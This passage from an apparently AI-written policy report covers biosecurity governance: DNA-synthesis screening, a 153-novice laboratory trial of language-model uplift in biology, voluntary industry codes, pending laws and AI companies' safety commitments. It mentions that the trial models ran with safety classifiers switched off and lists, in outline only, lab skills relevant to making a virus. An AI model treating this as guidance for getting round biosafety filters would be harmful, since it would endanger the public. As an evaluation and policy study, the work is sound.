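The arrangement is a useful precedent for developers who fear that no journal will publish a paper with restricted data. The team used the same route for its 2026 paper, and the final *Science* article contained much more information than the preprint, so the arrangement did not simply add secrecy. But few university laboratories could pay for an endowment. Most would need an organisation like IBBIS to take their material at little or no cost, and editors willing to accept the terms without long negotiation. Other scientists will be able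 to judge the arrangement better once they know how many people apply, how many are refused and how long a decision takes.

### Why the companies could cooperate

This problem was unusually suitable for joint work. None of the DNA makers wanted to supply a toxin, and a scandal at one would hurt the others. A few software developers serve many DNA makers, so fixes to four products could reach much of the industry. The team could also measure success easily, by running the same sequences through the old and new versions of the software.

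The fix also required nothing of the people who build protein-design models. That same week, a university laboratory could have released a model that designs proteins to bind any target, without changing its weights or assessing its risks, and the updated screening would still have caught some harmful designs. Wittmann thinks this is the right approach. He argues in the podcast that because the same model can produce good and bad proteins, safeguards should operate more on the whole system than on individual models, and that DNA screening should be only one of several safeguards.

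### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio were paying for a large laboratory study of uplift in human participants. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were short.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people from around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight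 weeks in the summer of 2025.

Participants attempted five tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. These were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA. The materials were safe and the tasks were separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

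The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Hardly anyone managed it.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
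| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main outcome was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

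Language models helped most with cell culture. Participants who had them succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended regularly, the difference in success rates was statistically significant. That difference could be due to chance, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices would complete such a task using the internet, about 28 percent would do so with a language model, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. The language-model group also got further through the work, with more people than the internet group at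 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The models most likely gave novices modest help, mainly in getting started. The trial did not show that the help was too small to matter. The Forum did not define "significant" help in its threshold, so a company could interpret the same interval as reassurance or as a warning.

### Why the models helped less than expected

In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants who used the models ordered supplies sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but novices often lack the knowledge to do so or to ask a better question.

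Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because cell handling is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Using the models more did not predict success in cell culture, and 40 percent of the people who had them never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images.

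The results look very different when the whole task is on a computer. The 4.16-fold gain in novices' accuracy that Chan and colleagues cite comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times as high. On a test that required long answers about virology, however, novices with and without an LLM scored about the same.

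A test score is therefore a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory. But the two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the gap between their results does not show how much of the difficulty comes from hands-on work.

### The age of the models

Participants in the laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. All of these models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warned in February 2026 that their results might not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology agents had already reduced some of the errors that held participants back.

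No published trial of similar size seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from planning exercises. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans for a hypothetical biological catastrophe with the model than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it measured experts' writing rather than novices' laboratory work.

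Repeating the trial would be worth the expense, with some changes. The researchers could use easier tasks or allow more time, so that enough people succeed for a difference to show. They could add a group with some laboratory training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes. They could also give some participants an agent that operates biological design tools, which the 2025 trial did not test.

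Outside researchers could not easily run such a trial without the companies, because the models in the 2025 trial had their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. Researchers who tested the public version of a newer model might end up measuring the filters rather than the model's abilities. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable, for instance, passes most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Even with the companies' full cooperation, no trial could cover the whole path to a weapon. Steph Guerra of RAND told the newspaper that researchers cannot test someone actually building one.

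### Paid for by the companies under test

The Forum's members include the makers of every language model in the laboratory trial. These companies had a clear interest in the result, because a finding of little or no uplift would make it easier to sell more capable models with fewer restrictions. Hong and colleagues thank staff from all six member companies for help with the study's design and operations.

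The researchers took strong precautions against bias in the results:

- They registered the main outcome publicly before participants began, and the full analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group.
- An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, using a public source of random numbers so that others could check the procedure.
- Staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.
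- The researchers published their analysis code.

They also disclosed changes to the study. For example, they lowered the standard for success in virus production after the trial ended but before they learned which participants had used language models. These conditions would have made it hard for a sponsor to bias the result.

The arrangements for publication were weaker. The Forum had promised that an independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, yet this board authorised publication. There is no sign that anyone tried to delay or soften the paper, and the companies would not have wanted to hide its main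 result. The board's independence would matter more if a trial found large uplift from a member's newest product. On a future board, funders should not vote on publication, though they could still warn the board about hazardous details.

Such precautions also cannot correct for the choice of research question. The trial studied novices, who are the main focus of the companies' safety thresholds, and left out the trained scientists to whom some of the same companies hope to sell. This can happen without bad faith, because funders tend to pay for answers to questions they are already asking. Governments and foundations therefore have a reason to fund some trials without the companies.

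The screening project had a different conflict of interest, because developers of screening software helped test their own products and could lose customers if those products did badly. Identifying the tools only by number probably made the developers more willing to take part, but it withheld useful information from buyers. Peer review offered some protection, and so does the IBBIS arrangement, which lets outsiders check the work. But Wittmann was an author of the original study and both follow-ups. The most convincing confirmation would come from a team with no connection to Microsoft or the software developers.

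### Producing knowledge and changing habits

Both collaborations show that companies with competing interests can produce useful work for others. The screening team repaired software, and the Forum and its partners paid for the largest public trial of its kind. Neither result shows that developers of AI models have become more careful in their routine work, because these were special projects that measured screening software and the performance of novices.

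The screening project came closer to changing habits. Its members kept a discovery confidential until a fix existed, then used the same access arrangement for their next paper. But they were already interested in biosecurity, and they had Microsoft's money and contacts. Alexanian recalls that signatories of the protein designers' commitments were excited by the paper in January 2025 because it contained real data, while earlier warnings had often contained little. Such evidence may well persuade developers to take misuse more seriously, but the training studies give little reason to expect that this alone would change what they release.

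Better evidence would come from developers who had no part in either project. IBBIS wants to make it easier for them to report a dangerous finding privately, before publishing it, to the people who need to respond. If IBBIS counted these reports and how often developers delayed publication until a repair was ready, outsiders could see whether the practice was spreading. For the laboratory trial, similar evidence would come from a company that stated in advance what result would make it tighten its safeguards, and then tightened them when a trial produced that result.

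## What earlier voluntary rules achieved

Developers made their first joint pledge about biological AI models less than three years ago, too recently to show whether such promises last. Voluntary rules in other fields have a longer record. Molecular biologists wrote safety rules for themselves in 1975, makers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily for about two decades, and AI companies have been making safety commitments to governments since 2023.

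### Asilomar and the grant conditions that followed

In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of this work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, their statement became the blueprint for the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH issued the guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

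The Asilomar scientists relied on their own agreement for less than a year and a half. After that, universities that ignored the rules risked losing money from the NIH, their main funder. Companies that took no NIH money were exempt, though many chose to comply. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can write rules a funder will adopt, but much weaker evidence about whether they will keep rules that nobody enforces.

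The scientists at Asilomar also had an easier problem. They dealt with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. A researcher who handles a dangerous organism carelessly may be the first to fall ill, so laboratory safety rules protect the people who follow them. The developer of a misused protein model would probably be in no more danger than anyone else.

Agreement was also easier when the field was small. The 1975 conference ended with one statement, while an anniversary summit in February 2025, which also covered AI, led to 27, each of which needed support from only a tenth of attendees.

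### The rival codes of 2009

DNA synthesis is the closest comparison to biological AI because the product is dual-use, suppliers compete across borders, and any harm would come from a customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the industry's rules back to a few companies that began checking orders in the early 2000s. Pressure for such checks grew in 2006, when a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless piece of smallpox virus DNA.

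That summer, seven companies founded a consortium to agree on common practices and lobby for sensible regulation. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A second group, which five German companies had founded in 2007, then drafted a code of conduct. Members would compare each order with a public database of known sequences, and a human expert would decide what the closest match was. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Many suppliers already did something close to this, but the experts' time was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling.

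In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper screening method in which software would check orders against a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. It would have been faster but would have caught fewer dangerous orders. Critics objected that many companies already had better screening, and by September the two manufacturers had withdrawn the proposal.

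The German group's code became final on 3 November. Sixteen days later, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required human review. The companies behind the cheaper method had adopted rules very similar to the German group's stricter code.

Competition could easily have lowered the standard, and nobody has shown exactly why it didn't. One likely reason is that the US government had been preparing its own guidance since 2007, and it published a draft eight days after the new consortium's announcement. Epstein and colleagues write that the industry acted partly to make sure any government requirements would be well reasoned. A visibly weak code would have made it harder for companies to argue that the details should be left to them.

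The consortium's protocol covers screening sequences, screening customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and obeying existing law. When software finds a possible match with a regulated pathogen or toxin, an expert can accept the order, reject it, or ask for more information about the customer. Members keep their screening records for eight years. They have revised the protocol several times, most recently in 2024.

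### What the consortium reached

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium's 36 member companies hold about 80 percent of the global market. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that there are roughly 200 gene-synthesis providers worldwide, so the members make up at most 18 percent of companies. Market share better indicates how much DNA is screened. The number of companies matters more to someone looking for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, although some non-members also screen.

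In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that companies were widely following the US government's voluntary guidance. Later tests, in which researchers posed as customers, found weaker compliance. IFP reports that a 2025 study found many providers shipping potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other specialists disputed the study's methods, but several unpublished tests supported its general conclusion.

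Outsiders cannot check the unpublished tests. The strategy paper's writers also work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that campaigns for compulsory screening, and they took part in one of the tests. Even so, the results are plausible, because a company can adopt a screening policy and apply it badly. Some suppliers that had declared compliance with a 2024 US framework later did poorly in tests. Good procedures can also fail if the software is weak, as the Microsoft-led project showed.

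Companies have a commercial motive to skip screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a competitor that doesn't screen may win the business. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so no supplier has had to face the consequences of being careless.

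Most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check would equal 7 to 20 percent of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. Cheaper checks remove much of the excuse for not screening, but a supplier still gains nothing by turning away a sale.

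To estimate how much protection partial screening gives, IFP's writers and a biosecurity consultant modelled an attacker who chooses a supplier, may get caught, and may try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers added almost no protection, but the benefits grew quickly above 50 or 60 percent. The writers want more than 80 percent of companies to screen. They compare screening to hidden radio trackers in cars, which reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid.

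This is more hopeful than the earlier calculation, in which an attacker needed only one unguarded model among 20. But it depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen orders and fearing that a supplier will report them. Open-weight models, by contrast, can be downloaded and tested in private, one after another, without any supplier noticing. Partial adoption therefore probably achieves less for open models than for DNA orders.

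The need to keep attackers uncertain also complicates the protein designers' 2024 commitments. Their drafters suggested a public list of suppliers that screen, but IFP warns that the list would also show an attacker which suppliers to avoid. It would reveal much less if every supplier had to screen.

### Three categories of sequence

Companies could not screen consistently while they disagreed about which sequences were dangerous. In 2010 the US government declined to provide a database of hazardous sequences because it had no objective way to decide what to include beyond sequences from already regulated pathogens and toxins. Companies therefore risked losing honest customers if they were cautious, or facing penalties if they were permissive and officials later took a stricter view.

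Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, argue that this uncertainty gave companies a reason to oppose strong enforcement. Their answer is the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which began work in 2024 with philanthropic money and now also collects fees from industry members. It brings together DNA makers, developers of screening software, scientists and policy specialists, who sort sequences into three categories:

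- benign sequences, which software should let through
- dangerous sequences, which it should flag
- disputed or uncertain sequences, on which companies may reasonably differ

A regulator could then penalise a company for missing a clearly dangerous sequence without punishing it for a reasonable decision on a disputed one. The disputed category is fairly small. When the older consortium analysed sets of test sequences, experts agreed on about 76 percent and actively disputed only 5 percent. The rest were too poorly studied to classify.

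These percentages describe test sequences rather than customers' orders, but they suggest that officials could enforce rules in the easy cases before settling every hard one. By September 2025 the new consortium had released standards for viruses with pandemic potential and for regulated toxins, and voluntary testing by outside organisations became available the next month. IFP reports that the consortium has now classified more than 1.1 million sequences.

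Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead because governments lack the staff for such detailed work and because security officials may restrict too much legitimate research. But companies may call a sequence disputed when flagging it would be expensive. Scientists from outside the industry can object, but publishing the reasons for each decision would be a better safeguard.

Developers of biological AI models have nothing as concrete. NTI's access framework has no cut-offs, and RAND's risk index does not name the tools it rated. A list of only the clearest cases, such as models trained on new data about how human viruses spread, would let a funder require assessments for those models while experts debated the others.

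### Why companies asked for a law

The June 2026 open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) asked Congress to make screening compulsory. It brought together scientists, security experts, DNA makers and the heads of AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise it.

The signatories call the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed". They argue that rapid progress could still wear down the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and that screening is worth having whatever one thinks of AI. This position helped the letter attract people who disagree about the technology. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside the heads of the companies.

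The DNA makers had a more immediate reason to want a law, because it would make competitors pay for the checks that responsible companies already carry out. Leaders of Twist Bioscience, Ansa and ATUM signed, as did James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main voluntary scheme. His call for a law makes it hard to maintain that the scheme is enough.

Self-interest may affect the details of a law, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule could protect the large companies from new rivals. They recommend clear public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers wouldn't have to build their own systems.

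### Where the law stands

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 January, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), it also provides for audits and for civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August.

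Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* called on Congress to combine them. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of at least 50 genetic letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the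 whole institution.

The biggest change is in how officials will check compliance. The 2024 framework let suppliers declare that they complied, but NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. However, the policy does not cover buyers without federal money, a later president could withdraw it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed.

Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports mixed reactions from three biosecurity researchers to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in replacing voluntary screening with verified screening but questioned whether NIST would have enough money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the rules but thought some of their terms too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover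 new benchtop machines but not those already in laboratories, and that people can modify pathogens without ordering a whole genome.

Other governments are at different stages.

| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Whom it binds | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Issued November 2026, full effect October 2027 |
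| United States | Senate and House bills | DNA suppliers generally | In committee |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In place since October 2024 |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The European proposal is the strictest. Mehta and Hopkins report that national authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. The British government has named compulsory screening a priority but has not yet imposed it. IFP cites a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimating that every £1 spent on compulsory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits from preventing pandemics. Any such estimate depends heavily on the likelihood of a deliberate pandemic, which is unknown.

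The rules may also arrive after the technology has advanced. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the US policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio, but wrote that recent advances in AI agents and DNA assembly mean current screening methods need improvement, and that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped.

### Scoring AI companies' promises

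In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and a year later nine more had joined. Their commitments included testing models for biological and other risks before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on their models' abilities and limits.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

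A zero means the researchers found no qualifying public evidence. A company may have excellent security but prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. The low scores therefore don't prove that 11 companies broke their word, but the public had no way of knowing whether they had. Epoch AI's count of safeguards on biological models has the same weakness.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out the limits beyond which they considered risks intolerable and what they would do as a model approached those limits. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits. Four other companies joined later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

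*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent.

These percentages are not comparable with those for the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks against good practice elsewhere, which is a higher standard than the companies had promised to meet. They also scored only what the documents contained, so a company could score well with a thorough framework and then ignore it. The clearer failure is that roughly two-fifths of the signatories had apparently published no framework many months after the deadline, even though publication was the easiest part of the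 promise to keep and to check.

Governments have continued to accept voluntary promises. In late September 2026, President Trump said that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The same month, California's governor signed a law requiring AI chatbot operators to assess risks before launch.

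### The conditions for keeping a promise

Differences between the cases help explain their results. Biological AI developers have some advantages over DNA makers, but most of the conditions below are less favorable to them.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | DNA synthesis | AI company commitments | Biological AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | A small scientific field | About 200 gene makers | 16 to 20 companies | Hundreds of teams, mostly at universities |
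| Ease of checking | Moderate, through each institution | Good, through test orders | Mixed, because much evidence is private | Mixed, because assessments often go unpublished |
| Cost of compliance | Delays and special facilities | Staff time and lost orders | High, but small beside total spending | Low for a basic assessment, high for managed access |
| Customer or funder pressure | Strong, from the NIH | Growing, from US grant rules | Limited | Potentially strong, but little used |
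| Threat of law | Real in the 1970s | Strong in the US and EU | Uneven | Weak for research models |

A small group can more easily agree on a rule and notice who has broken it. So many teams build biological AI models that most of them will never meet, but a consortium of a few dozen laboratories could still include the developers of the most capable models or of the base models that others fine-tune.

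Small groups do not always keep voluntary commitments, however. Far fewer AI companies made commitments in Seoul than there are DNA makers in the world, yet several missed a simple deadline. They faced no penalty, and few customers choose a chatbot because its developer has published a safety framework.

Voluntary rules are easiest to check when outsiders can observe the promised behaviour. A tester can order DNA and see whether the company asks questions. A scientist can download an open protein model and test whether leaving out viral data has weakened it, but cannot tell from the model whether its developers consulted a biosecurity expert or considered delaying the release.

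A DNA maker can cover added costs with a small charge on each order, but a university laboratory that gives its model away has no sales from which to recover them. Almost any team can still afford a short risk assessment.

Pressure from funders has the best record. It turned the Asilomar recommendations into lasting practice, and it can influence suppliers in other countries. IFP spoke with a German supplier that had started using better screening software because customers wanted DNA they could buy with US federal grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign suppliers have good reason to meet American conditions.

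The same kind of pressure could work on biological AI. A funder could withhold the final payment of a grant until the laboratory completed its risk assessment. It would not need to discover every model or find a way to punish developers. This would miss the minority of models that companies build with their own money.

The threat of legislation seems to strengthen voluntary rules. The DNA synthesis companies improved their voluntary code while officials were drafting guidance, and in the 1970s biologists knew that Congress was considering bills on recombinant DNA. Developers of biological models face little of this pressure, because AI rules in the US and the EU mostly don't cover research models.

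### Preparation for law, or a way to delay it?

On one reading of this history, voluntary rules make later laws easier to write and pass. Companies learn which checks are practical, build the tools and find where the rules are unclear, and officials can then adopt what works. The US government's 2010 guidance drew on existing industry protocols, and the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium has done classification work that governments had avoided for years. Companies that already comply may also come to support a law, as the June letter shows.

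AI companies' safety frameworks followed a similar path more quickly. In September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul summit, California enacted a law requiring the largest frontier developers to publish them. Legislators would have found it harder to require these documents if no company had already written one.

The other reading is that voluntary rules give governments an excuse to wait. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended compulsory screening standards and a requirement that federally funded scientists buy only from compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. In 2015, the Venter Institute again described the benefits of a funding condition. The new US policy will bring one fully into force in October 2027, almost 21 years after the board recommended it.

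Signs of good compliance may have made that delay easier to accept. When the first guidance appeared in 2010, Gronvall praised it as adaptable and cheap, and argued against calls for stricter oversight. By 2021 she was testifying for a Maryland bill that would have required suppliers to be certified. Its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group objected, arguing in part that the federal government should regulate instead.

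Other factors besides voluntary rules contributed to the delay. The advisory board thought that regulation would be difficult because scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence. A government review that began in 2018 stalled for two years. A funding condition was due to take effect in April 2025, but a new administration revoked the order behind it, then issued a replacement 15 months after its own deadline. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted sooner if the industry had done nothing.

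The preparation theory explains the content of the DNA rules well, because much of that content came from industry, but it does not explain their timing. Years of voluntary screening produced no binding federal rule until fears about AI gave politicians a new reason to act. The Asilomar recommendations, by contrast, became binding quickly because the NIH was ready to adopt them and already controlled the funding.

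A pledge is less likely to become an excuse for delay if it names who should take over and when. Developers could ask their main funders to make a voluntary assessment a grant condition after a two-year trial, unless the trial showed that it didn't work. The trial would give developers time to improve the procedure and set a deadline for funders to accept it or explain why not.

The signatories of the 2024 commitments agreed to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. From October 2027, the US government will require the laboratories of American protein designers with federal life-science grants to use certified screening suppliers. The signatories also promised to assess a model's risks before releasing it, but no major funder appears to have made this a condition of its grants.
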